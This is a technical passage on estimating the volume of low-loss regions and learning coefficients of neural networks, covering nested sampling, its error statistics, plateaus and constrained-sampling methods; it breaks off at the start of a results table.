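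*Learning Capacity* gives some evidence for a plateau. It defines a version of the exponent for a finite number of examples N, based on how fast the test loss falls as N grows. The researchers trained 100 networks at each of about 15 values of N and found that this capacity levelled off at both small and large N. At large N it was only about 5,800 for a residual network with 298,542 weights, and about the same for a recurrent language network with 13.5 million. However, they usually obtained these numbers by fitting an S-shaped curve, which is flat at both ends by construction, though they report that a polynomial fit gave similar estimates. The measurements also use the test losses of networks trained in the ordinary way, so they don't establish a plateau in the volume.

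Extrapolation can also fail. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) estimates the coefficient at several temperatures, plots the estimates against 1/log β (in the notation used here) and takes the intercept of a fitted line. This suits the bias from multiplicity, which is linear in 1/log β. In the example with 10,000 directions, however, the values at β = 10³ and 10⁵ give an intercept of 4,000, and those at 10⁵ and 10⁷ give 6,000, while the true value is 5,000.

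One can instead choose a tolerance ε and report λ(ε). Bushnaq and colleagues call 2λ(ε) the effective parameter count at that scale. They want to treat networks that differ only by noise as the same, which the limit ε → 0 would not do. They leave the choice of ε open, but suggest basing it on the variation between seeds when comparing networks trained from different random seeds.

### When the assumed minimum loss is wrong

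To calculate ε, one must subtract the minimum loss. Suppose that V = cε^λ exactly, but the assumed minimum is too low by δ. The apparent tolerance is then ε + δ, and the measured slope is

d log V / d log(ε + δ) = λ(1 + δ/ε).

If the error δ in the assumed minimum loss is 10% of ε, the slope is off by about 10%, too high if the assumed minimum is too low and too low if it is too high. Reducing ε lowers the logarithmic bias but makes this error worse, because δ stays fixed. If the assumed minimum is too low, the slope also rises as ε falls, which could be mistaken for the gradual appearance of weakly curved directions.

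The usual error is to set the minimum too high, because training stopped before the network's loss reached the true minimum. The Langevin estimate then falls by βδ, the same relative error. In the earlier example with a mean excess loss of 0.0014, stopping 0.001 above the minimum reduces the estimate from 100 to about 28. If δ exceeds the mean excess loss, the estimate becomes negative. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) warns of negative estimates, since stochastic training need not reach an exact minimum. A classifier that labels every training example correctly may have no minimum to reach, because scaling up its output weights keeps reducing the cross-entropy loss towards zero.

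One solution is to use a quantity that does not depend on the minimum. When V = cε^λ, the excess loss under the weights e^(−βε) has variance λ/β². Subtracting the minimum from the loss doesn't change its variance, so λ is β² times the variance of the loss itself. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses this to avoid estimating the minimum. The paper still treats values measured during training as finite-scale quantities, because the network may not be at a minimum. With volumes, one can similarly plot the reciprocal of d log V/dL against L. This reciprocal equals (L − L₀)/λ, where L₀ is the minimum loss, so the plot is a straight line with slope 1/λ that reaches zero at L₀. But this means differentiating the measured volumes twice, which amplifies their errors.

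Another solution is to change the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a behavioural loss, the mean squared difference between the outputs of the changed network and those of the original. It is zero at the original parameters, whether or not training has finished. Scherlis and Belrose prefer the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two networks' predictions, which has the same advantage.

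The exponent of a behavioural loss can differ from that of the training loss, and it is lower for some networks that cannot fit their data. For example, suppose a network with one parameter w outputs w² and the target is −1. The best parameter is w = 0 and the excess squared error is 2w² + w⁴, so the training loss has λ = 1/2. The behavioural loss is w⁴, which has λ = 1/4. This is an exception to the claim by Bushnaq and colleagues that the behavioural exponent is never lower. They argue that giving the same outputs is a stricter condition than having the same average loss.

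### Does the prefactor matter?

Lau and colleagues call the prefactor "less significant" than the exponent, although they note that some researchers use log c to measure complexity. Participants in an online discussion of Scherlis and Belrose's paper disagreed about whether the prefactor can be ignored. One side argued that only dimension matters in the end, because a three-dimensional sphere of good parameters takes up more of the prior than a two-dimensional circle of any size. Computers store parameters with finite precision, so the sphere's advantage is finite, but a prefactor would have to be enormous to overcome it.

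The other side agreed that the exponent dominates the prefactor in the limit of infinite data, but pointed out that its advantage is only a factor of log n. It isn't clear that a 301-dimensional sphere is "bigger" in any useful sense than a 300-dimensional one with a much larger radius. Dimension is also not sharply defined when the curvatures roughly follow a power law.

We can compare the two effects using −log V(1/n) = −log c + λ log n, the complexity penalty for a minimum with n examples. Suppose minima A and B have the same loss, but A has one more free direction, so its λ is lower by 1/2. With a million examples, this lowers A's penalty by ½ log n = 6.9, which corresponds to a factor of 1,000 in volume. Suppose also that the prefactors would be equal if the free regions of A and B had the same width.

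- If A has three free directions and B has two, and B's free region is twice as wide in each, B's prefactor is four times as large. This reduces B's cost by only 1.4, so A wins by 5.5 and has 250 times the volume.
- If A has 301 free directions and B has 300, and B's region is just 5% wider in each, B's prefactor is 1.05³⁰⁰, or about 2.3 million, times as large. This reduces B's cost by 14.6, so B wins by 7.7 and has about 2,300 times the volume. A overtakes B only when n exceeds about 5×10¹².

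(The full free energy also contains −log Γ(λ+1), which favours B by a further factor of about √λ. With λ near 100 this is a factor of ten, too small to change either winner.)

Both sides are therefore right about the mathematics, but in a network with thousands of parameters the prefactor can easily determine the outcome at realistic n. In general, if A's exponent is lower by Δλ and B's prefactor is larger by a factor R, A outweighs B only when n > R^(1/Δλ). R can grow exponentially with the number of directions, so a small difference in λ may matter only with an impossible amount of data.

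The tolerance also affects how much of the volume one attributes to the prefactor. In the two-parameter example, the volume law has c = 4√2 and exponent 1/2 at tolerances above 5×10⁻⁷, and c = 2,000π and exponent 1 below that. Someone with a million examples should use the first pair of values, although only the second describes the limit as the tolerance goes to zero.

Lau and colleagues give another reason to prefer the exponent, which is that it doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Near the minimum, a smooth, invertible change of coordinates stretches volumes only by factors between two positive constants, so it may change c but cannot change λ or m. The volume itself changes even if the parameters are just measured in different units. This is a serious problem for volumes without a prior. It's less serious for prior probabilities, which stay the same if the prior is transformed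 along with the parameters, but they still depend on the original prior.

### Volume formulas based on second derivatives

The prefactor can be calculated from the curvatures, but this can fail when the Hessian H has a zero eigenvalue. The ellipsoid formula, which the online primer *Hessian and Basin volume* starts from, then gives an infinite volume. That is correct for L = w₁² + w₂² in three dimensions, where the near-optimal region is an infinitely long cylinder, but for L = w₁² + w₂⁴ the volume is finite because the quartic term bounds the region at a distance that can't be calculated from the second derivatives.

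Neural networks usually have Hessian eigenvalues equal to zero. In experiments on small networks, *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) found that enlarging a network mainly added eigenvalues at or near zero. Even if none were exactly zero, the product of the eigenvalues would be very sensitive to errors in the smallest ones.

Dropping the zero eigenvalues and multiplying the rest gives a finite number, but this is the volume of a cross-section. Using it amounts to treating every flat direction as having length 1 in whatever units are chosen, so it cannot fairly compare minima with different numbers of flat directions.

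Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, kept only the k largest eigenvalues and used the sum of their logarithms as a measure of inverse volume. They trained networks with 3,781 parameters to fit their training data, adding mislabelled examples to some runs to obtain solutions that did badly on test data. The bad solutions had much larger eigenvalues and so, by this measure, smaller basins. For a network with about half a million parameters, they estimated the sum of squared eigenvalues instead, because computing the eigenvalues themselves required too much computation. The measure could not separate solutions that performed equally well, and they conjectured that this was because it is only a rough estimate of the volume.

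The sum of the eigenvalues, or of their squares, is a poor substitute for the determinant. Eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01 give an ellipse with the same area as eigenvalues of 1 and 1, but their sum is 50 times as large and the sum of their squares is 5,000 times as large. Large eigenvalues dominate both sums, but a small eigenvalue can affect the volume just as much. The primer makes the same criticism of most published measures of flatness.

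The primer's own repair is to add a constant to every eigenvalue, replacing H with H + (α + k/σ²)I, where I is the identity matrix, α is the strength of weight decay (a penalty on squared weights), σ is the standard deviation of the initial weights and k is a number near 1. The formula then gives a finite volume for a minimum of the original loss, so one can compare such minima at a fixed tolerance. But the tolerance enters only as ε^(d/2), so the slope is d/2 for every network, however degenerate. This happens because the formula shrinks flat directions along with the others as ε falls, although only the prior actually limits them. Adding 2ε/σ² instead of k/σ² would fix this, because a flat direction would then keep a half-width of σ at every tolerance. For quadratic losses, the slope would again reflect the number of directions that the loss constrains.

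If weight decay is actually part of the loss, it adds curvature, and a minimum where every eigenvalue of the total loss's Hessian is positive has λ = d/2. But some directions can remain flat. In a two-layer linear network, for example, rotating the hidden layer and undoing the rotation in the next layer changes neither the output nor the sum of squared weights.

Scherlis and Belrose encountered infinite volumes in practice. In their handwritten-digit data, several pixels were always blank in the validation set, so the weights attached to those pixels could change without limit and without effect. They replaced ordinary volume with probability under the Gaussian distribution that initialises the network. This measure is always finite and does not require the loss to be quadratic.

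## Nested sampling and the estimate of the exponent it gives

Drawing parameters from the prior and counting those with excess loss below ε fails in high dimensions because almost none of the draws meet that condition. If the true volume is V, an estimate from n draws has a relative error of about 1/√(nV), so 10% accuracy takes about 100/V draws. If V = ε^λ with λ = 50 and ε = 0.01, then V is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and this would take 10¹⁰² draws.

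The remedy is to estimate the small volume as a product of many moderate ratios. Suppose we choose decreasing tolerances so that each sublevel region has a tenth of the volume of the one before. If we can draw random points from one region, the share that lie in the next estimates the ratio of the two volumes, and 100 such ratios multiply to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. With n draws per region, each ratio has a relative error of 3/√n and the product has an error of 30/√n. An accuracy of 10% therefore takes 90,000 draws per region, or nine million in total. Walter (2014), in *Point Process-based Monte Carlo estimation*, traces this idea to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951. Engineers use it, under the names multilevel splitting and subset simulation, to estimate the probability of rare failures.

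Nested sampling is a version that does not require choosing the tolerances in advance. Skilling (2006) developed it in *Nested Sampling for General Bayesian Computation* to compute the evidence, the average of the likelihood over the prior. That calculation produces the volumes we need here as an intermediate result.

### The algorithm

Skilling's description uses the likelihood, which is high where the loss is low. In terms of loss, the steps are:

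1. Draw K live points from the prior and compute the loss of each.
2. Find the live point with the highest loss, record that loss as the new ceiling and discard the point.
3. Make a constrained draw, which is a random draw from the prior restricted to parameters with loss below the ceiling. Add it to the live points, so that there are K again.
4. Multiply the estimated volume, which starts at 1, by e^(−1/K), and go back to step 2.

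The result is a list of decreasing losses, with an estimated volume of e^(−i/K) for the i-th loss. To get the evidence, one would multiply the likelihood at each loss by the volume between that loss and the next, and add up the products.

For step 3, we could draw from the whole prior until a point falls below the ceiling, but Murray, Ghahramani and colleagues point out in *Nested sampling for Potts models* that this becomes exponentially slower as the run goes on. The next section covers the Markov chains that normally replace this method. Until then, we assume that every constrained draw is exact and independent.

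The algorithm uses the losses only to rank the points, so which points it discards depends on the level sets of the loss, not on its actual values. *Nested Sampling for Uncertainty Quantification and Rare Event Estimation* (2023) calls this a "remarkable property". Replacing a positive loss by its logarithm or square root would therefore not change the run. We also don't need to know the minimum loss L₀ until the run is over. We can convert the recorded losses to excess losses afterwards, and repeat the conversion with several values of L₀ to see how much the estimate changes.

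### How much volume each replacement removes

The rank X of a parameter setting w is the share of the prior that has a lower loss than w. The best setting has rank 0 and the worst has rank 1. If no two settings tie, the rank of a random draw from the prior is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because by definition 30% of the prior has a rank below 0.3, and likewise for any other share. This holds for any loss function and any number of parameters.

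The K live points therefore have K independent uniform ranks. The worst live point has the largest rank, t, which is also the volume below its loss. All K ranks are below s with probability s^K, so t has density K t^(K−1), which is the Beta(K,1) distribution. The other K − 1 ranks are uniformly distributed below t, and so is the rank of the point added by the constrained draw. This is the same situation as at the start, but with the available volume reduced from 1 to t, so each further replacement multiplies the volume by a new, independent Beta(K,1) factor.

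On a logarithmic scale, the factors are even simpler. The probability that −log t exceeds x is the probability that t is below e^(−x), which is e^(−Kx). So −log t is an exponential variable with mean 1/K and standard deviation 1/K. Adding up i independent drops gives

log V = −i/K, with a standard error of √i/K.

With K = 500 live points, reaching a volume of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ takes about 115,000 replacements, and the error in log V is 0.68, so the volume is correct to within about a factor of two. Using fewer points takes less computation but is less accurate. Murray and colleagues plot the volume for a run with eight live points. After 2,000 steps it has fallen to about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, with an uncertainty of a factor of about 270 in either direction.

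Walter describes the same result as a Poisson process. With one live point, the values of −log V at successive steps are like the arrival times of random events with an average rate of one per unit of time. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014) proves the underlying lemma that each conditional draw lowers the log-probability by an exponential variable with mean 1. With K live points, the events arrive K times as fast. The number of steps M needed to get below a fixed loss therefore has a Poisson distribution with mean K log(1/V), where V is the volume at that loss.

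Walter concludes that M/K has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate of log(1/V). The corresponding estimate of the volume, e^(−M/K), is too large on average, by about 26% for V = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and K = 500. Using (1 − 1/K)^M removes this bias. The exponent depends on log V, so it needs no such correction.

Walter compares the variances of the estimates from nested sampling and plain counting, and finds that nested sampling replaces the factor 1/p with log(1/p). For p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰, this factor is 230 instead of 10¹⁰⁰. An accuracy of 10% then takes about 23,000 live points and 5.3 million constrained draws, compared with nine million draws for fixed levels a factor of ten apart.

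### From the number of steps to the exponent

The estimator of λ follows from this shrinkage law and the volume law. Suppose V = cε^λ over some range of losses. Then each drop in log V is λ times the corresponding drop in log ε. Since the drops in log V are independent exponential variables with mean 1/K, the drops in log ε are independent exponential variables with mean 1/(Kλ), so the loss falls only slightly at each step when λ is large.

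If r steps lower log ε by a total of D, the probability density of the observed drops is (Kλ)^r e^(−KλD). This is largest when

λ̂ = r/(KD),

which is the number of steps divided by K times the total drop in log ε. The relative error is about 1/√r, whatever the values of K and λ. The estimate is also slightly too high on average, by a factor of r/(r − 1), which is negligible after a few hundred steps.

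We can also fix the two tolerances in advance and count the number of steps, M, between them. M then has a Poisson distribution with mean equal to K times the difference in log V, even if the volume does not follow a power law. Dividing M by K times the difference in log ε therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the average finite-scale exponent λ(ε) between the two tolerances.

Skilling's paper already contains this estimator in a different notation. To describe the density of states, Skilling estimates the slope of log volume against log likelihood over r steps as (r ± √r)/K divided by the change in log likelihood. Because only the ranking of the points matters, we can replace the likelihood with 1/ε, and the slope becomes λ(ε). The random error is 100% for a single step. Skilling notes the usual trade-off in numerical differentiation, that a longer interval reduces the random error but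 gives less information about the slope at any one point.

Nested sampling can estimate the exponent much more accurately than the volume. For the earlier bowl with 1,000 parameters between −1 and 1, λ is 500. With K = 100, the roughly 470,000 steps from the prior to ε = 0.01 leave an error of 6.8 in log V, a factor of about 900 in volume. But the last 196,000 of those steps, from ε = 0.5 to 0.01, are enough to estimate λ as 500 ± 1.1. Random errors that accumulate before ε = 0.5 multiply all the later volumes by the same factor, so they affect the estimate of the prefactor c but not of λ.

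### The same estimator in the statistics of extreme values

Large incomes and insurance claims often follow a power law, in which the probability that an observation Y exceeds y is approximately C y^(−α). The exponent α is called the tail index, and statisticians have a well-developed theory for estimating it. If we draw w from the prior and set Y = 1/ε, then Y exceeds y with probability V(1/y). When m = 1, this probability is c y^(−λ), so the learning coefficient λ is the tail index of Y.

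The standard way to estimate a tail index α is the Hill estimator. It averages the logarithms of the k largest of n observations and subtracts the logarithm of the next largest, which gives an estimate of 1/α. Kevei and Viharos (2024), in *Generalized Rényi statistics*, also write it as an average of k scaled gaps, where the gap between the logarithms of the j-th and (j+1)-th largest observations is multiplied by j. For an exact power law, a result by Rényi implies that these scaled gaps are independent exponential variables with mean 1/α, so the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√k.

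Nested sampling does the same calculation with a different multiplier. In the Hill estimator, nobody replaces a point after removing it, so the multiplier falls from k to 1. In nested sampling, each removed point gets a replacement, so the multiplier stays at K. One formula covers both cases:

λ̂ = r / Σ KᵢΔᵢ,

where Kᵢ is the number of points just before the i-th removal and Δᵢ is the drop in log ε that follows from it. Walter's paper brings nested sampling and power-law tails together, but uses them to estimate the mean of a heavy-tailed variable. It finds that nested sampling can do this with a finite variance in cases where the variance of an ordinary average is infinite.

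The replacements let nested sampling reach much smaller losses than prior draws alone. If V = ε⁵⁰, the lowest loss among a million prior draws is typically about 0.76. The Hill estimator applied to all million draws would give λ to within 0.1%, but the estimate would describe only losses between about 0.76 and 1, where a real network may behave quite differently than it does near its minimum.

The theory of the Hill estimator also warns of bias when the power law is only approximate. *On Tail Index Estimation based on Multivariate Data* (2014) notes that the estimator "can be significantly biased", depending on k and on how quickly the tail approaches a power law. Kevei and Viharos simulated 5,000 observations from a slightly modified power law and found that the estimator worked only for small k. Translated into volumes, their example corresponds to

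ε = V^(1/2)/(1 + V/2).

Its true exponent is 2, but the finite-scale exponent is 6 at V = 1, 2.2 at V = 0.1 and 2.02 at V = 0.01. Kevei and Viharos add that the conditions that would rule out this bias cannot be checked in practice. They also describe choosing k as a key difficulty. In nested sampling, the equivalent choice is the range of ε over which to count steps.

The logarithm in the volume law causes a bias of this kind. For λ = 50 and m = 2, the average slope between ε = 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶ is about 49.9, or 0.2% too low. With K = 500, the random error over the same range is 0.24%, so one run is not enough to distinguish this case from an ordinary power law with a slightly smaller exponent.

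### How many steps a run takes

Over a range in which the power law holds, the expected number of steps is Kλ times the drop in log ε. The following examples assume V = ε^λ, so that the power law holds for the whole prior:

| λ | K | Range of ε | Steps | Relative error in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 to 10⁻³ | 345 | 5.4% |
| 50 | 500 | 1 to 10⁻³ | 173,000 | 0.24% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1 to 10⁻³ | 34,500 | 0.54% |
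| 10⁶ | 1 | 1 to 10⁻³ | 6.9 million | 0.04% |
| 10⁶ | 1 | 1 to 0.99 | 10,000 | 1% |

The number of parameters does not appear in this calculation. A quadratic loss that depends on only 100 directions has λ = 50 whether the network has 100 parameters or a billion, and the expected number of steps is the same. Skilling makes the same point about a ten-parameter example, which could equally well have had one parameter, because dimension affects the algorithm only through the constrained draws. The computation needed for each step can therefore still depend heavily on the number of parameters.

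If λ is large, one live point gives more than enough statistical accuracy. The last row of the table shows that 10,000 steps are enough to measure an exponent of a million to within 1%, but they reduce ε by only 1%. For the same exponent, reducing ε by a factor of 1,000 takes 6.9 million steps. That would take eight days even if each step needed only one loss evaluation lasting a tenth of a second.

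Usually the power law does not hold for the whole prior, so the run must first descend to the range where it does. This takes K log(1/V) steps, where V is the volume at the top of the range. In the example with 1,000 parameters, the near-optimal ball fits inside the cube only when ε is at most 0.5, and at ε = 0.5 its volume is 10⁻¹¹⁸⁷. Reaching that volume takes about 2,730 steps per live point, and continuing to ε = 0.01 takes about 1,960 more, so more than half of the run comes before the exact power law begins. Skilling similarly expects reaching the important region to take more work than crossing it.

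We can reduce this computation in two ways. First, we can start the run at a lower ceiling if we can make K independent draws constrained to lie below it, because the slope depends only on ratios of volumes. Second, we can replace the prior with a uniform distribution on a small ball around the trained network w₀, which the local learning coefficient requires anyway.

Several computers can share the work. Skilling shows that merging and sorting the recorded losses from separate runs gives the same statistics as a single run with the combined number of live points. So 500 runs with one live point each are equivalent in principle to one run with 500, though in practice having more live points within a run helps, because the survivors can serve as starting points for the constrained draws.

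### When there is more than one region of low loss

Nested sampling has no temperature, so it can handle some loss functions on which temperature-based methods fail. Those methods weight parameters in proportion to e^(−βε), so most of their samples lie at a loss ε where d log V/dε = β. If several values of ε satisfy this equation, the samples can form separate groups, and a chain that starts in one group may never reach the others. Nested sampling instead passes through every level of volume in turn.

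Skilling demonstrated this with a model of 1,000 atoms in a row, each in one of two states. Ordered arrangements, in which long runs of neighbouring atoms share the same state, outweigh disordered ones by a factor of e³⁰⁰ in the final distribution. But they are so rare that a conventional simulation starting from disorder failed to find them in a trillion attempted changes. Nested sampling reached them after about 700 steps per live point.

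Murray and colleagues found a similar advantage in a Potts model, in which each site of a 16 × 16 grid has one of ten colours and neighbours tend to match. They estimated the logarithm of the model's normalising constant, for which an extensive reference calculation gave 11.2. Two versions of nested sampling gave 12.2 ± 2.4 and 14.1 ± 1.8, while two versions of annealing, which changes the temperature gradually, gave 1.5 and 1.2.

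Separate basins remain a problem. Another of Skilling's examples has 20 parameters and a narrow peak of likelihood on top of a peak ten times as wide. The narrow peak contains about 99% of the posterior probability. When both peaks have the same centre, 100 steps with a single live point are enough to cross the narrow one. But if the narrow peak is moved to one side, the region splits in two at some ceiling, and the part around the wide peak has e³⁵ times the volume of the part around the narrow one. A good chance of finding the narrow peak would then require about 10¹⁵ live points.

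The same can happen with the global learning coefficient. The minimum with the smallest local exponent determines it, but that minimum's basin may hold only a tiny share of the volume at the level where it separates from the others. If no live point is in the basin at the split, and later draws never find it, the run will give the exponent of a different minimum. The formula for the random error does not account for this, and repeated runs may all miss the same basin.

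### Published analyses of the error

Most research on the statistical error of nested sampling concerns the evidence. Skilling estimated the error in the logarithm of the evidence as √(H/K), where H is roughly the logarithm of how much smaller the posterior region is than the prior. He reasoned that reaching the posterior takes about KH steps, and that this number fluctuates by about √(KH).

Keeton (2011), in *On statistical uncertainty in nested sampling*, derived a different formula from Skilling's for the uncertainty in the evidence, working directly from the mean and variance of the shrinkage factors. The two formulas look unrelated but gave almost the same answers. In a test with a four-parameter Gaussian likelihood and 400 live points, Keeton ran the algorithm 1,000 times and found a relative spread of 0.094 in the evidence. Skilling's formula gave 0.094 and Keeton's gave 0.096. A test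 with a skewed likelihood and 600 live points found a spread of 0.106, compared with predictions of 0.102 and 0.103.

Fowlie, Li and colleagues (2022) explained the agreement in *Nested sampling statistical errors*. When the error is small, both formulas for K times the squared relative error have the same leading part, which is the posterior average of log(1/V), minus 1. The formulas can differ if the posterior is spread over very different volumes. In an example with four separate phases and 1,000 live points, repeated runs had a spread of 0.133, while Keeton's formula gave 0.134 and Skilling's gave 0.148.

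Fowlie and colleagues also proved that the uncertainty calculated from a single run approximately equals the spread between repeated runs, which researchers had previously assumed. We can check this for λ. After a single run, the drop in log ε is known, but the drop in log V has a relative uncertainty of 1/√r. If we repeat the run with the same number of steps, our estimate of the drop in log V is always r/K, and the observed drop in log ε varies by the same relative amount. In both cases, the relative error in the exponent is 1/√r.

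Fowlie and colleagues constructed likelihoods that rise without limit as the volume shrinks. In some cases, the estimated error in the evidence kept growing as the run continued, even though the true evidence was finite. The error in λ does not have this problem as long as the power law holds, because each further step adds information about the same exponent.

All these results assume exact constrained draws. If poor draws make the average drop in log V 5% larger than 1/K, the estimate of λ will be about 5% too low, however many steps the run takes. The actual error could therefore be about twenty times as large as a calculated error of 0.24%.

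### Ties and plateaus in the loss

The shrinkage law also assumes that no two parameter settings have exactly the same loss. This fails when the loss has a plateau, a region of positive volume where it is constant. For example, a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no output bias outputs zero on every training example if all its hidden neurons are inactive on those examples, so all such weight settings have the same training loss. Ties are even more common if we measure performance by the number of classification errors, which is always a whole number.

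Fowlie, Handley and Su (2020), in *Nested sampling with plateaus*, explain why this biases the volume. Suppose q of the K live points lie on a plateau at the highest current loss. The algorithm removes them one at a time, and each replacement must have a strictly lower loss. Normally a replacement can itself be the next point removed, which slows the descent, but here it cannot be removed until all the tied points are gone. The volume therefore shrinks faster than the standard formula assumes. The formula multiplies the volume by e^(−q/K), but the correct factor is about 1 − q/K, the share of live points not on the plateau.

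The difference is small if q is much smaller than K. With 100 live points, 50 of them on the plateau, the formula gives 0.61 instead of 0.50. With 90 on the plateau, it gives 0.41 instead of 0.10, so the estimated volume is about four times the correct value.

The corrected algorithm removes all the tied points before replacing any of them. The number of live points falls by one with each removal, so the successive drops in log V are 1/K, 1/(K−1), 1/(K−2) and so on. After the last removal, the algorithm draws q new points from below the plateau. In the example with 90 tied points, this gives a factor of 0.105, close to the correct 0.10. The correction can also be applied to a finished run if the original algorithm required each replacement to have a strictly lower loss.

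Skilling broke ties by giving each point a random label and ranking tied points by their labels. Murray and colleagues do the same with an extra random variable whose effect is smaller than the computer's rounding error. This restores the shrinkage law, but the constrained draw must then cover the whole plateau as well as everything below it. On a large plateau, most proposed points will fail because of their labels. Fowlie and colleagues warn that some programs would search only part of the plateau and so give wrong volumes. Of the seven nested-sampling programs they compared in 2020, only two handled plateaus, both with labels, and two others produced output that users could correct afterwards.

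*Nested Sampling And Likelihood Plateaus* (2020) proves that the integral behind the evidence calculation remains valid when the likelihood has plateaus, and proposes handling them in a separate step before the main run. A plateau affects the exponent only if it lies within the range of ε used for the estimate. A plateau at a higher loss changes the prefactor but not the slope at lower losses.

A run stops when it reaches a plateau at the minimum loss. Once all the live points have that loss, no parameter setting has a lower one, so the sampler cannot make another constrained draw. The volume has then stopped shrinking at a positive value, and the exponent is zero. With an inefficient sampler, a run can also stall at a higher plateau when regions of lower loss exist but are too small to find. Skilling notes that the likelihood does not guide the search there, and finding the lower region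 may depend on random exploration.

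## Drawing parameters uniformly below a loss ceiling in high dimension

Each step of nested sampling needs a constrained draw, which is a sample from the prior restricted to parameter settings whose loss is below the current ceiling. For simplicity we take the prior to be uniform, so the draw must be uniform over this region. We can check whether a setting is in the region by computing its loss, but we have no formula for the region itself. Buchner (2023) calls the constrained draw the crux of nested sampling in *Nested sampling methods*, a survey of the algorithm and its variants.

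### Fitting a shape around the live points

The live points show roughly where the region is. One family of programs fits an ellipsoid around them, enlarges it to reduce the risk of missing part of the region, and draws points from it until one has low enough loss. MultiNest, a popular program of this kind, fits several ellipsoids when the live points form clusters.

This works badly with many parameters. Widening an ellipsoid by 5% in every direction multiplies its volume by 4 in 30 dimensions and by 10²¹ in 1,000, so nearly all the draws land in the extra space. Without the enlargement, the ellipsoid may cut off part of the region. For the favourable case in which the region really is an ellipsoid, Buchner fits this formula to the number of loss evaluations per draw:

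exp[(6.83 d^1.9 / K)^(3/4)].

With K = 400 live points, this gives about 400 evaluations at d = 30 and 3×10¹⁴ at d = 100. Keeping K above 7d² avoids this exponential growth in evaluations, but requires seven million live points for 1,000 parameters. In practice, MultiNest starts to break down at about 30 parameters.

### Walking inside the region

With more parameters, programs use a Markov chain. The chain usually starts from a copy of a surviving live point and moves below the loss ceiling until its position no longer depends on where it began.

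The simplest chain is a random walk, which proposes a small random step and stays put if that step would raise the loss above the ceiling. In a d-dimensional ball of radius R, a typical point is only about R/d from the surface. Most directions are nearly parallel to the surface, so the walk can take steps of about R/√d, but longer steps nearly always end outside the ball. A random walk with steps of length s takes about (R/s)² steps to travel a distance R, so this walk needs about d steps even in a perfect ball.

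Slice sampling chooses its step length automatically. It takes a line through the current point, extends a bracket along the line until both ends are outside the region, and draws points from the bracket, shortening it after each failure, until one is inside. Hit-and-run slice sampling does this along a new random direction for each update. *Nested Slice Sampling* derives the best initial bracket width, about 1.36 times the length of the line inside the region. A bracket that is too narrow requires extra evaluations in proportion to the shortfall, while the extra evaluations for one that is too wide grow only logarithmically. By default the program makes d updates per draw.

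Long, thin regions are harder. In high dimensions, the same paper shows, a random line through an ellipsoid with half-widths sᵢ has about the same typical length as one through a ball whose radius R satisfies

1/R² = average of 1/sᵢ².

The narrowest directions dominate this average. If 1% of the half-widths are 0.001 and the rest are 1, then R is 0.01. Each update moves about a hundredth as far as it would in a ball of radius 1, so crossing the wide directions takes roughly 10,000 times as many updates. More generally, Kroupa, Csányi and Handley (2025), in *Resonances in reflective Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, note that the mixing time of hit-and-run depends on the square of a condition number, defined as the radius of the smallest ball containing the region divided by the radius of the largest ball inside it.

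The usual remedy is to rescale the coordinates using the covariance of the live points, which turns an ellipsoid into nearly a ball. A full covariance estimate needs more than d live points, and for a million parameters the matrix has 10¹² entries. *Nested Slice Sampling* suggests keeping only the diagonal in very high dimensions, but this helps only if the long directions roughly follow the coordinate axes.

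### Reflecting off the boundary

Gradients offer a way to travel further. A particle moves in a straight line with momentum p until it crosses the ceiling, and then bounces:

p′ = p − 2(p·n)n,

where n is the unit vector along the gradient of the loss. Lemos, Malkin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Gradient-Guided Nested Sampling for Posterior Inference*, argue that a few bounces are enough for each draw. A slice update explores one direction, so covering the space takes about d of them, whereas every gradient contains information about all d directions. If the number of live points also stays fixed, the total number of evaluations grows only linearly with d. In a later version, Lemos and colleagues (2024) reported average errors in the log evidence of 0.03, −0.05 and 0.10 on three test problems, all smaller than the spread between runs.

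However, finding exactly where a particle crosses the ceiling takes a lot of computation, so programs usually reflect it after it has overshot. Kroupa and colleagues report that nested sampling with such reflections underestimates the evidence by an amount that grows with dimension, and does not seem to scale beyond tens of dimensions. To find out why, they released many particles from one point in a 100-dimensional ball. The particles spread as a thin shell and then gathered again near the opposite side. Their directions mixed much faster than their distances from the centre, so short chains returned points too close to the boundary. Adding noise to the momentum, as Lemos and colleagues do, damped these oscillations in a ball but slowed mixing in a cube.

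### How poor mixing changes the exponent

Chains that are too short tend to make the estimate of λ too high. If new points stay too close to the ceiling, each replacement shrinks the volume by less than the assumed factor of e^(−1/K), so the loss falls too slowly for the number of steps counted. If the copies never move, the live points all become copies of the best one and the loss stops falling. Using one live point is especially risky because there is no other live point to copy, so the chain has to start from the discarded point, which is exactly at the ceiling.

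If the fitted ellipsoid repeatedly cuts off part of the region, the estimate of λ will be too low. Cutting off volume only once changes just the prefactor at lower losses.

One check is whether the rank of each new point among the live points is uniformly distributed, as it should be if the draws are exact. Buchner gives a version that also shows the direction of the bias. It is not very sensitive to small errors. In simulations with samples of 1,000 ranks that never fell in the last 4% of the range, it detected the problem only 20% of the time. It also cannot detect a basin that no live point has reached. A more direct check is to repeat the run with more updates per draw and see whether the slope changes.

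### How many parameters are within reach

Graphics processors make it practical to run many chains in parallel, as *Nested Slice Sampling* does. On a 103-parameter model of stock-market volatility, it made 37 million loss evaluations in 79 seconds on one processor. Its log evidence estimate of −571.25 ± 0.18 was close to the −571.02 ± 0.19 from a gradient-based annealing method. Scaling much further will probably require gradients, according to the paper.

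*Nested Sampling with Slice-within-Gibbs* (Yallup, 2026) went further without them by using the structure of the loss. The method suits models of many objects in which each object has its own parameters and a few more are shared. The total loss is a sum with one term per object. If the total is s below the ceiling, one object's term can rise by up to s, so checking a change to that object's parameters requires recomputing only that term. The number of full loss evaluations per draw therefore stays roughly constant as objects are added, instead of growing in proportion to their number.

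Yallup tested this on a Gaussian model whose evidence is known exactly, with 1,000 live points and five runs per row:

| Parameters | Method | Full loss evaluations | True log evidence | Estimate and spread | Predicted error |
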